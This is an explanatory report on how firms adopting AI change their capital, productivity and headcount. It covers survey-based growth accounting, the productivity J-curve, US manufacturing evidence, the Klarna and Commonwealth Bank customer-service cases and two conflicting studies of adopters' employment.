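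### What executives say about their own capital

Baslandze and colleagues tried to measure the change in capital by asking executives how AI had affected their firm's revenue, employment and capital in 2025, and what effects they expected in 2026. They defined capital as the book value of property, equipment and intangible assets such as software. They then applied the growth-accounting formula to each firm.

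Suppose an executive attributes to AI a 1.5% rise in revenue, a 0.5% rise in capital and a 0.4% fall in employment. With α = 0.3, the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in revenue per worker | 1.5 − (−0.4) | 1.9% |
| Growth in capital per worker | 0.5 − (−0.4) | 0.9% |
| Contribution of capital deepening | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 points |
| Contribution of TFP | 1.9 − 0.27 | 1.63 points |
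| Share due to capital deepening | 0.27 / 1.9 | 14% |

Nearly half of the capital deepening in this example comes from having fewer employees. Even if the firm had bought no new capital, its capital per worker would have risen by 0.4%, because fewer people would be sharing the same equipment. Capital deepening therefore doesn't always mean that a firm has invested.

Across the surveyed firms, AI raised revenue per worker by an average of 0.6% in 2025, and executives expected a further 1.8% in 2026. Capital deepening accounted for about 15% of the gain. The share was probably larger at firms with 500 or more employees, where executives expected AI to raise capital by 1.1% and reduce employment by 0.7% in 2026. With α = 0.3, these averages imply that capital deepening accounts for more than a fifth of the gain at large firms and about a ninth at small ones.

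The 15% is a rough estimate because executives chose from ranges. The smallest increase they could report was "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. An executive whose firm's capital had grown by 0.5% would probably have chosen "little to no change", which counted as zero. The average gains were also not typical, since the median firm's answers on revenue and employment implied no growth in revenue per worker in either year.

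A second method gave similar results. Baslandze and colleagues counted only each firm's actual spending on AI hardware and internal development as investment, and divided it by the firm's existing capital. Capital deepening then accounted for 16% of the gain in 2025 and 24% in 2026. They had a spending breakdown for only 183 firms and assumed the others were similar. Still, the two methods rely on different answers, and by both estimates most of the gain came from something other than capital the firm owns.

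Renting could explain much of this. The median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, and the median book value of capital was $6 million. Suppose one firm matched both medians and spent the whole $35,000 on rent. If it bought the equipment instead, at four times the yearly rent as in the furniture shop's case, its capital would rise by 2.3%. That would add 0.7 percentage points to output per worker, more than a third of the average gain that executives expected. Because the firm rents, the addition is zero. The example exaggerates the effect, since firms spend some of the money on training and on developing their own systems.

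### What the leftover growth contains

Baslandze and colleagues call the other 85% revenue-based TFP because it reflects prices, profit margins and changes in what the firm buys from others, including rented AI, as well as efficiency. It therefore can't be treated as a free improvement in efficiency. Suppose the furniture shop has $1 million in revenue and pays $15,000 for an AI subscription that brings in $15,000 of extra sales. With the same staff and equipment, its revenue-based TFP rises by 1.5%, but the extra sales only cover the subscription.

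Measuring value added, which is revenue minus the cost of intermediate inputs, avoids this problem. Aldasoro and colleagues repeated their main estimate with value added per employee and found a gain of 3.4% instead of 4.1%, though this estimate is less precise. Firms in their study therefore seem to have gained more than they paid to suppliers.

When asked directly, executives in the US survey said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, three times the 0.6% implied by their answers on revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue takes time to catch up while firms experiment and learn, as in the productivity J-curve. They note that the 1.8% is close to the gain implied by the same executives' forecasts for 2026. But both figures are based on the executives' opinions, so optimism could explain the match equally well.

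### Whether firms plan to buy more capital

The typical firm's capital could start to grow as its use of AI matures. The Bank of Canada asked firms that used AI, or planned to, how it would affect their capital spending. According to Chawla and Arnburg, about 30% expected AI to increase their capital spending over the next three years, including 10% that expected an increase of at least a tenth. Only 4% expected a decrease. More firms expected no material effect over the next 12 months (31%) than over three years (16%).

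Ferrando and colleagues found that euro-area firms expected to put an average of 9% of their total investment into AI over the following year. In the US survey of financial executives, the median firm's AI spending was less than 1% of its capital expenditure. Some of this difference probably comes from comparing an average with a median. Firms may also include AI subscriptions when researchers ask about "investing" in AI, even though their accountants don't count subscriptions as investment.

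Euro-area firms that made significant use of AI expected more growth in fixed investment than non-users did. AI may lead to investment, or expanding firms may buy more of everything, including AI. Planned spending also seems to depend partly on what firms believe their rivals are doing. In an experiment within the euro-area survey, researchers told some firms how much their domestic competitors had invested in AI. Firms had underestimated the share of competitors investing by about 18 percentage points on average, and those given the information raised their own planned AI investment rate by nearly two points.

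Capital per worker rises only if capital grows faster than employment, so none of these plans is a forecast of it. If a firm buys servers but its workforce grows as fast as its capital, its capital per worker stays the same.

### Where the physical capital goes

The companies that supply AI are investing on a very different scale. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the cash these companies' operations bring in. A 200-megawatt data-centre campus costs roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

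The $800 billion is nearly three times the $280 billion that Barrero and colleagues estimate all private US firms will spend on AI in 2026. Technology companies can invest more than these firms spend because they also serve consumers and foreign customers and are building for demand they expect later. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, though. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that capital expenditure at the big technology companies includes projects unrelated to AI. It also leaves out some data centres that they lease.

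In a Federal Reserve study, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate data-centre investment more directly, using records of individual projects. In December 2025 they forecast that US data-centre investment would reach an annual rate of $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Their forecasts for 2027 ranged from $360 billion to $930 billion. Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* that by September 2026 US spending on data centres and other information-processing hardware had overtaken investment in housing.

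Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 furniture shops, each with ten employees and $1 million of capital, or $100,000 per worker. An AI vendor then hires 50 people from abroad and builds a $50 million data centre, and each shop pays the vendor $15,000 a year for access. The shops' own capital per worker hasn't changed. But the economy now has $1.05 billion of capital and 10,050 workers, so its capital per worker has risen by about 4.5%, to roughly $104,500.

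Growth accounting classifies the gains from rented AI differently for a shop and for the whole economy. If the AI helps a shop sell more, the extra revenue counts as total factor productivity (TFP), because the shop has added no capital. Across the economy, the subscriptions cancel out, since they are a cost to the shops and income to the vendor. The data centre still counts as new capital and accounts for at least part of the extra output. Adopters' measured gains can therefore be mostly TFP even while capital per worker rises across the economy.

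The new capital may be in a different country from the firms that use it. If the shops were in Italy and the data centre in Virginia, capital per worker would rise in the United States, while the shops' revenue would rise in Italy. Ferrando and colleagues cite estimates that digital investment made up about 13% of total investment in the euro area in 2025, compared with 27% in the United States. European firms that rent American AI could become more productive with very little increase in capital per worker at home.

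Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data-centre buildout had by itself raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is imported. But an imported server adds as much to US capital as one made domestically, so the small effect on GDP doesn't mean that capital per worker has risen only a little.

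Computing equipment, however, goes out of date quickly. If the equipment in the $8.2 billion campus lasted five years, its owner would have to spend about $1.1 billion a year to replace it. As data centres age, more of the yearly investment will go on replacements, which don't increase capital per worker.

### Comparison with the computer boom of the 1990s

In the 1990s firms bought their own computers and software, and capital deepening was central to the rise in productivity. Baslandze and colleagues cite Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, who found that capital deepening from information technology and growth in total factor productivity contributed about equally to that rise. The 15% for AI looks very low by comparison.

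The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 1990s figure covers the whole economy and the 15% describes the average firm in a survey. The survey mostly leaves out the companies that build data centres, which do most of the investing. Baslandze and colleagues also cite a St. Louis Fed analysis that found AI-related investment contributed at least as much to US GDP growth in 2025 as information technology did during the dot-com boom. Capital deepening across the economy could therefore be as important as it was in the 1990s. The two periods differ more clearly in who owns the equipment.

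Renting makes it easier for a firm to try AI, since it can start with a few subscriptions and cancel them if they don't help, whereas a firm that bought servers in 1998 was committed for years. To make rented AI useful, the furniture shop still has to organise its order records, teach its staff to check the software's answers and decide who handles the cases it can't settle. Most of this work never appears on a balance sheet, although it can raise output for years, much as a machine does. Some of the growth that these studies attribute to TFP may therefore be a return on unmeasured capital.

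## How firms reorganise work around AI, and what it costs them

The furniture shop can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon, but making it useful takes months. Most of the cost is the time of existing staff. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning the spending on data, software, training and new procedures needed for AI to pay off.

European firms that invested more in training, or in software and data, seem to have gained more from AI, although the estimates are imprecise. US manufacturers that used early forms of AI lost productivity at first and grew faster afterwards, but four years later this growth had made up only a small part of the average loss.

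### From a new tool to a new operation

The smallest change a firm can make is to add a tool to an existing procedure. A shop might give each customer service agent a program that drafts replies, and pay for subscriptions and a few hours of training. Agents still read every case, correct the drafts and take responsibility for the result. If each agent saves twenty minutes a day, customers may get faster replies, but the shop can't easily cut a shift.

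A bigger change is to reassign steps between people and software. A chatbot answers customers first and passes whatever it can't settle to an agent. The shop has to connect the chatbot to the order records, write down rules that experienced agents knew from memory, and limit the refunds the chatbot may approve. Agents spend their day on the hard cases, and one of them reviews the chatbot's conversations. Lee expects such shifts to reduce the need for some support staff while increasing the need for oversight, integration and validation. They may also change how many people a manager can supervise and how junior staff earn promotion.

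The shop can go further and redesign jobs across the whole operation. Suppose most disputes are about whether a sofa was intact when it left the warehouse. Warehouse staff could photograph every sofa before dispatch, software could compare those photographs with the customer's, and the shop could let its few remaining agents settle unresolved disputes on the spot. The shop would then have to retrain people who never used the chatbot, and run the old and new procedures side by side until it trusts the new ones. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar costs in factories. When AI speeds up one stage of production, a plant may need more automation at the next stage, larger stocks of half-finished goods or a backup line in case the system fails.

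Studies of AI adoption often don't separate small reorganisations from large ones. Aldasoro and colleagues grouped firms that used AI in part of the business with firms organised entirely around it, so the 4% productivity gain they found is an average across both.

### What training, data and organisation add

The European survey also asked firms how much they had invested in six kinds of assets in the previous financial year. Aldasoro and colleagues divided each amount by the firm's total assets and estimated how much AI's effect on revenue per employee depended on this ratio. The table shows how much AI's effect changes when the ratio rises by one percentage point, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

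| Investment | Change in AI's effect (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Training | +5.9 | 1.0 to 10.8 |
| Software, data and IT | +2.4 | 0.4 to 4.4 |
| Organisation and business processes | +1.2 | −1.2 to 3.6 |
| Land and buildings | +0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| Machinery and equipment | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Research and development | −0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |

For a firm that invested nothing in training, the estimated effect of AI on productivity was 3.5%, which is not clearly different from zero. For a firm that spent 1% of its assets on training, the estimate was 9.4%. At firms without AI, each percentage point of assets spent on training was associated with only 1.9% higher productivity.

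One percentage point of assets is a large amount to spend on training. For a shop with $1 million in assets and ten employees, it is $1,000 per employee in one year, several times what the typical US firm spends on AI. The 5.9 points therefore don't measure the return on a half-day course for every employee.

The ranges are probably also too narrow, because Aldasoro and colleagues inferred each European firm's adoption from similar US firms, and these standard errors ignore the uncertainty in that matching. When the researchers allowed for it in their main estimate, the standard error rose from 0.015 to 0.019. A similar rise here would leave the training and software results just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Firms also chose how much to train, and a firm that has good managers or expects to grow may train more and get more out of AI without the training causing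 the gain.

The point estimate for spending on organisation and business processes is half the size of the one for software and data. This is surprising, because economists who study technology tend to treat reorganisation as the main source of its benefits. But the estimate's range includes the software figure, and the data are too noisy to show either that spending on organisation helps or that it helps less than spending on software.

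The survey may also miss most of what firms do to reorganise. A consultant's fee for redrawing the shop's claims procedure counts as investment, but if the owner and two agents work out a better procedure over a month of evenings, the shop may record nothing. Small differences in recorded spending would then be weak evidence of how thoroughly firms had reorganised. Timing could also hide an effect, because the survey measures spending in the last financial year and a new procedure may slow people down before it helps them.

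The average may instead be near zero because reorganisation helps some firms and hurts others. McElheran and colleagues found signs of harm in older American factories.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes the fall and later rise in measured productivity mainly to what statisticians fail to count.

Suppose the shop has ten employees who each bring in $100,000 of sales a year. The shop spends one employee's worth of time building the new claims system in the first year, and half as much in the second. If the system works, each $100,000 of work on it raises sales by $30,000 a year, starting the following year. The number of employees stays the same.

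| Year | Staff time spent on the system | Sales if it works | Change from year 0 | Sales if it fails | Change from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 | – |
| 1 | 10% | $900,000 | −10% | $900,000 | −10% |
| 2 | 5% | $980,000 | −2% | $950,000 | −5% |
| 3 | 0% | $1,045,000 | +4.5% | $1,000,000 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | $1,045,000 | +4.5% | $1,000,000 | 0% |

If the system works, sales per employee follow a J-shaped curve. In the first year they fall by 10%, although the staff work as hard as before. The staff produce $900,000 of sales and spend $100,000 worth of time on the system, but the accounts record only the sales, so measured productivity is too low. From the third year, sales are 4.5% higher with the same staff and equipment. The rise comes from a system that took $150,000 worth of staff time, but growth accounting attributes all of it to total factor productivity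 (TFP), so measured productivity growth is too high. The shop recovers its lost sales in the fifth year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it included the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software. They estimated that investment partly from the stock market, where investors pay more for a company than its recorded assets are worth if they think it has built something valuable. The correction depends on investors being right. In the last two columns of the table, the shop also spent $150,000 of staff time, and adding that to its output would count a failed project as an asset.

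### Losses and later growth at US manufacturers

McElheran and colleagues helped the US Census Bureau write survey questions about AI and linked the answers to plants' production records. About 23% of manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021, for purposes such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. The survey came before ChatGPT, and the plants were using AI that predicts and recognises, such as machine vision.

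In one test for short-run effects, they followed about 55,000 firms from 2012, when they assumed that none used AI, to 2017. At firms with AI use one standard deviation higher, sales fell 2.6% relative to other firms with similar staff, equipment and other inputs, and productivity fell 1.9%. In another test, they compared some 28,500 plants in 2021, adjusting for management practices, workers' education and other digital technology. Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.3% lower total factor productivity. These negative results are notable because well-run firms usually adopt technology earlier, which would make AI look better than it is.

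Their most striking estimate, a 44% fall in TFP, is much less reliable. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants that adopt it and plants that don't, they used managers' reports of what had prevented or delayed AI use. Plants that did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use, dividing the difference in output per worker by the difference in AI use gives the effect of AI on output per worker. A similar calculation gives the 44% fall in TFP.

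Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by about twelve. Managers who name a lack of AI expertise have at least thought about what AI would require. If their plants are 1% more productive for unrelated reasons, the estimate is off by about 12 points. The comparison group also includes plants held back by cost, the most common barrier at 43%, and plants with no use for AI, at 28%. McElheran and colleagues defend the method by showing that in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where naming a lack of expertise made no clear difference to AI use, it made no clear difference to productivity either. They also say that the 44% applies only to marginal adopters, about 3% of plants. A loss of 1% to 2% is the safer estimate for the average firm.

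Part of the loss seems to be real, unlike the shop's missing $100,000, which was only a gap in the records. Using the same answers about expertise, the researchers found that AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods and the number of industrial robots, and reduced the number of workers. The sizes of these effects are as doubtful as the 44%, but their directions fit a factory partway through rebuilding its production process.

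The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, many of which gave up useful management practices. Fewer shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues compare these plants with a car plant in earlier research, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to fix them. A plant that installs AI-based monitoring may stop collecting that knowledge from workers before the software can replace it. They calculate that losing these practices explains roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less than others, while a strategy of keeping costs low gave no clear protection.

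Results for firms using AI improved after 2017. Among firms that survived to 2021, AI use one standard deviation higher in 2017 was associated with 0.8% faster growth in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in sales per worker over the four years. The estimates imply a larger difference in sales per worker at younger firms, with growth about 2% faster at a firm in its first year, 0.8% faster at a ten-year-old firm and 0.3% faster at a 25-year-old one.

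These numbers don't establish that the initial decline is temporary, although MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes it that way. The average adopter's extra 0.5% in sales made up less than a fifth of the 2.6% loss in the earlier period. The comparison is rough, because only the earlier estimate holds staff and equipment constant. McElheran and colleagues say they can't locate the point at which AI's overall effect becomes positive, and warn that the growth figures are probably too favourable.

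One reason is that firms which closed before 2021 are missing from the data. If ten adopters start with equal sales, two close and the other eight grow by 5%, the ten firms' combined sales fall by 16%, but the data show only the survivors' growth. Gains may also appear at plants other than the one that bears the cost. In firms with several plants, the researchers estimated that AI at one plant raised labour productivity by about 40% at plants that hadn't adopted it. That estimate relies on the same fragile method, but a comparison of individual plants would miss any such benefit.

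### Klarna's customer service

In early 2024, Klarna, a payments company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* describes those 700 as contractors and puts the saving at about $40 million a year, or roughly $57,000 per contractor. Sequoia has invested in Klarna, so it has a financial interest in the company's success.

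Human agents still handled the complicated cases, and in May 2025 Klarna began recruiting more agents. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a person, and described a flexible workforce modelled on Uber's. The trade news site Customer Experience Dive (2025) quotes Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester as saying that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. Klarna maintained that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

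Both accounts could be true. Suppose 80% of customers were satisfied before the change. If satisfaction rises to 85% for the easy two-thirds of questions and falls to 70% for the hard third, the average is still 80%. A firm that tracks only the average would miss the drop in satisfaction on hard questions.

Klarna's assistant kept taking on more work after the company resumed hiring. By late 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million compared with what the company thinks it would otherwise have spent. Customer Experience Dive (2025) had earlier reported a more concrete figure from Klarna's results, a fall in service costs from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, though the assistant was not yet in use for the first of those two years.

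Klarna (2026) reported customer-service and operations costs of $58 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Revenue rose by 27%, or by 18% excluding $69 million from selling customers' debts, which had brought in nothing the year before. Service costs are therefore growing somewhat more slowly than the business. The profit-and-loss statement has no separate line for AI, so some of the cost of building and running the assistant may be included in technology and product development, which rose from $120 million to $130 million.

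Klarna's own workforce shrank much more than its service costs. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports a drop from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, which it attributes to a hiring freeze and voluntary departures. Klarna (2026) credits AI for much of its efficiency and says revenue per employee has reached $1.24 million. But the fall in headcount is poor evidence of what the assistant did, because the count starts more than a year before the assistant went live and, if the agents it replaced were contractors, probably never included them.

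### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller change within weeks. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. According to the Finance Sector Union, which represents its staff, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but employees reported that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime and that team leaders were answering phones. In August the bank dropped the cuts, apologised, and said its assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant.

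Even on the bank's own figure, the cuts look too large. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, that is roughly one day's work out of five for each job, or the work of perhaps nine or ten people in total. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, or have had other reasons for the cuts.

Klarna handed a large share of simple questions to software, then had to rebuild its capacity to answer the rest. Commonwealth Bank kept its capacity, but only after a public dispute. Neither company has published the cost of changing course, including managers' time, overtime and lost customers.

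### Telling a slow return from a bad investment

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This could mean that most companies are still in the dip of the J-curve, or that most of the spending has been wasted.

The share could even stay constant while companies make progress. Suppose that 37 of 100 companies using AI see an effect on profit. A year later another 26 of them do, but the survey has also added 70 newcomers that see no effect yet. The share is now 63 of 170, still 37%. To check for this, McKinsey would have to report results by the year each company adopted AI. Under the J-curve, companies that started in 2023 should report gains much more often than those that started in 2025, and the 2025 group should catch up two years later. If the 2023 group doesn't report gains more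 often, the J-curve's delay is a poor explanation for its results.

The J-curve is hard to refute unless someone says when the upturn should come, because any disappointing year can count as part of the dip. In McElheran and colleagues' data, the average firm had not fully recovered within four years. Language models may produce gains sooner than machine vision did, because a firm can start with a subscription without rebuilding a production line. If so, companies that adopted chatbots in 2023 should be seeing results by now.

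A convincing test would follow firms from before they adopted AI, keep counting those that cancelled it or closed, and record the hours staff spend on reorganising. In the shop example, first-year sales fall by 10% and staff spend the same hours on reorganising whether or not the system works. In the second year, half an employee's time returns to ordinary work, which restores $50,000 of sales in either case. A working system adds another $30,000, so the two cases differ in whether sales recover by more than the returned staff time accounts for.

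That difference is only 3% of sales, and sofa sales could easily rise or fall by more than that in an ordinary year. The shop would learn more from counting how many disputes each agent settles in an hour and how many customers come back with the same complaint, if it started counting before it bought the software.

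## What happens to headcount at firms that adopt AI

Researchers outside a firm can count its employees, though they seldom have data on how many disputes each agent settles. One study from June 2026 found that firms spending heavily on AI increased their headcount faster after adopting it, but another from the same month found that headcount grew more slowly at adopters than at similar firms.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. The faster growth was at small firms, mainly in software and media, many of which may have been about to expand anyway. For larger adopters, both studies are consistent with little change in headcount or slightly slower growth, and executives report much the same about their own firms. Layoffs that companies attribute to AI have risen sharply in 2026, but the announcements rarely show whether software has already taken over the work.

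### Firms that pay for AI

Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment records to data from Revelio Labs, a company that builds employment histories from public online profiles. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, so none of them is independent of the companies whose data they use. Their sample contains 21,559 US firms, 5,633 of which adopted AI. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI vendors at least $100.

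High-intensity adopters are roughly the top third of adopters, ranked by average monthly AI spending in the first three months divided by the number of employees just before adoption. They spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month, compared with $2.78 for the other adopters.

Firms that adopt AI tend to be growing already. In the year before adoption, the median adopter's headcount rose by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same intensity group that adopted later. Suppose two design studios each employ 20 people. One starts paying for AI in 2024 and has 24 employees a year later, while the other hasn't adopted it yet and has 22. The estimated effect of AI would be the gap between them, about 9%.

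Over the two years after adoption, total headcount at high-intensity adopters averaged 10.2% more than at later adopters, though this gap widened a great deal over the period. Entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. At adopters outside the high-intensity group, total headcount was 0.6% lower than at later adopters, which is not clearly different from zero.

| Months since adoption | Headcount at high-intensity adopters, relative to later adopters |
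|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3% |
| 3 | +2.0% |
| 6 | +7.4% |
| 12 | +20.7% |
| 18 | +31.9% |
| 24 | +57.1% |

The average is much lower than the later figures because the data cover many more firms in their first months of adoption than in their second year. The 57% figure comes from relatively few firms and is very imprecise.

These gains are surprisingly large for the money spent. The average high-intensity adopter has 27 employees and at first spends about $900 a month on AI. A 10.2% rise in headcount adds nearly three people, whose salaries would total about $340,000 a year at the group's average. AI may have helped the firm win enough business to pay them. But a firm with rising sales or new money from investors can afford both more staff and more AI, even if neither causes the other.

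In three of the 11 months before adoption that Kharazian and colleagues tested, headcount at high-intensity adopters differed significantly from headcount at later adopters. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such month on average, so this also makes the comparison less reliable. The Information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms, had no significant differences before adoption. High-intensity adopters there had 13.4% more employees after adoption, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 27%. No other sector showed a statistically significant gain.

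Each firm counts equally in these percentages, whatever its size. The 1,664 high-intensity adopters employed about 44,000 people before adoption, while the 3,969 other adopters employed about 768,000. If the percentages applied equally to firms of every size, the high-intensity adopters would have gained about 4,500 jobs and the others would have lost about 4,600. The uncertainty is much larger than either number, since the range for the other adopters runs from a loss of 28,000 jobs to a gain of 20,000. The results are good evidence against large job losses at these adopters so far, but they don't show whether adopters as a whole gained or lost jobs.

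### Firms that tell investors about AI

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, identified adopters from earnings calls, quarterly meetings in which managers of listed companies present results and answer analysts' questions. They searched 340,361 calls for terms related to AI, then used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each passage described AI the company was actually using or investing in. The model's classifications matched those of human readers for 87% of 500 test sentences.

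A firm counts as an adopter once its calls describe such use in two consecutive quarters. Of the 13,331 firms in the data, 2,756 qualified by the end of 2025. Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 of them to firms in the same broad sector that never adopted and had similar size, profit margins, debt and recent growth. They compared yearly growth before and after ChatGPT's release in the last quarter of 2022. The table gives the difference between adopters and their matches in percentage points, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

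| Yearly growth in | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.5) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
| Revenue | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | +0.7 (−0.9 to 2.4) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | +1.6 (−0.1 to 3.3) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the earlier period as the dip in the productivity J-curve, when adopters paid for AI without cutting staff. They interpret the later period as the start of labour substitution, partly because companies were describing more internal uses of AI by then.

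The table gives stronger evidence of a change in revenue than of a change in employment. The two employment estimates differ by only 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error, so they don't show a real difference even though only the later one is statistically significant. The contrast was sharper in an earlier draft, from March 2026, which split firms by when they first described using AI. Employment growth fell by 1.7 points at firms that first described using it in 2023 or later, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points at the others.

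Roughly half of the later gain in revenue per employee comes from slower employment growth, and that half would appear even if AI did not increase sales.

A firm's headcount can also grow more slowly without the firm cutting any jobs. A company with 1,000 employees that grows by 3% a year has 1,093 after three years. If AI reduces its growth to 2.3% a year, it has 1,071, which is 22 fewer, but it may never have laid anyone off.

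### Why the studies disagree

| | Kharazian and colleagues | Rice and Guerrini |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | US customers of Ramp | Listed companies in over 90 countries |
| Sign of adoption | Payments to AI vendors | Statements in earnings calls |
| Comparison | Firms that adopt later | Similar firms that never adopt |
| Main result | Headcount 10.2% higher at high-intensity adopters, no clear change at others | Employment growth 0.7 points a year lower after late 2022 |

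If employment growth slows by 0.7 percentage points a year, headcount is about 0.7% lower after one year and 1.4% lower after two, for an average of 0.7% over the two years. The estimate for Ramp's less intensive adopters is −0.6%. These firms employ about 95% of the adopters' workers in the Ramp sample, so the two studies' estimates are almost the same for most workers, though both are imprecise. The estimates differ mainly for the small firms that spend the most per employee.

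Firm size explains part of the difference. High-intensity adopters in the Ramp data have 27 employees on average, while the median adopter in Rice and Guerrini's March draft had about 1,900. A small firm can double its sales by winning a few clients, but a larger company that already serves much of its market has less room to grow when its costs fall. The larger company also has more people doing the same task, so it can cut jobs when AI saves them hours.

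The sector results make the disagreement harder to explain. Kharazian and colleagues found the clearest gains in software and media, but Rice and Guerrini found a larger slowdown at US technology companies (1.4 points a year) than elsewhere (0.8 points). Listed technology companies cut costs after interest rates rose in 2022. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that this could affect their results, but the slowdown remained significant when they excluded US technology companies.

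The studies also differ in which firms they count as adopters. Those that measure payments to AI vendors include spending on tokens and rented computing power, so they may count a start-up that sells its own AI product as a high-intensity adopter. If the start-up hires because customers want AI products, its growth is weak evidence of what happens when a furniture shop uses AI for customer service. Studies that use earnings calls identify companies whose managers want investors to know about their AI. Some of those managers may be planning to restructure and may present AI as part of the plan.

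Whether adopters are compared with later adopters or with firms that never adopt doesn't explain the conflicting results. When Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that never adopted, the gain rose to 12.6% for high-intensity adopters and 6.5% for the others. Those figures are less reliable because adopters had already been growing faster for most of the previous year. Rice and Guerrini avoid much of this problem by matching adopters with firms that had similar past growth. In their March draft, adopters' employment growth was 0.2 percentage points lower without matching, a statistically insignificant difference, and 1.1 points lower with matching.

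Matching firms on their past can't remove differences in what they are about to do. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees raises $5 million in March. It buys AI subscriptions in April, starts hiring, and employs 30 people a year later. A similar start-up still has 20 employees at that point because it raises its money and adopts AI later. The two had the same headcount until March, so the comparison treats the whole 50% gap as an effect of AI, even though the first firm had also just raised money. This could matter a lot in the Ramp data, where 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of other firms. For listed companies, the bias may be in the opposite direction if firms that are about to cut staff are more likely to talk about AI.

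Some of the adopters' gain may also be business taken from rivals, as in the French study of robots. Taking business from rivals can't explain Rice and Guerrini's result, because losses at non-adopters would make adopters look better by comparison. It probably explains only a small part of the Ramp result, because the customers could have come from many firms outside the sample.

The most likely explanation is that expansion at small, well-funded firms inflates the 10.2% figure, while restructuring at listed companies may exaggerate the slowdown. Researchers could test for the inflation by matching Ramp's customers on recent fundraising as well as past growth. Aldasoro and colleagues found no significant effect on employment in their European study, which is also consistent with a small effect at the typical adopter.

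### What executives say about their own firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The executives reported that AI had little effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, but they expected modest declines. Executives can report AI's effect on their firm even when outsiders have no suitable comparison, but they have to guess what would have happened without it.

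The US financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues similarly thought that AI had reduced their firm's employment by an average of 0.01% in 2025, at large and small firms alike. For 2026, large firms expected cuts and small firms expected slight growth. Weighted to represent the US economy, these answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% range of 262,000 to 741,000.

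High-skill services and finance account for about three-quarters of the expected fall. The estimates for other sectors are too imprecise to rule out no change. When asked which roles AI would replace, half of the firms said none, 44% described at least some replacement and 6% were unsure.

The US executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expected AI to reduce headcount by 1.2% over three years, or about 0.4% a year, which matches the financial executives' forecast. That would be roughly 1.6 million jobs if it applied to all private employees. Barrero and colleagues think such forecasts are too negative, because they leave out jobs at firms that don't exist yet and the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. But the executives made these forecasts before the price cuts of July 2026, so they may have underestimated how much work AI would soon do cheaply.

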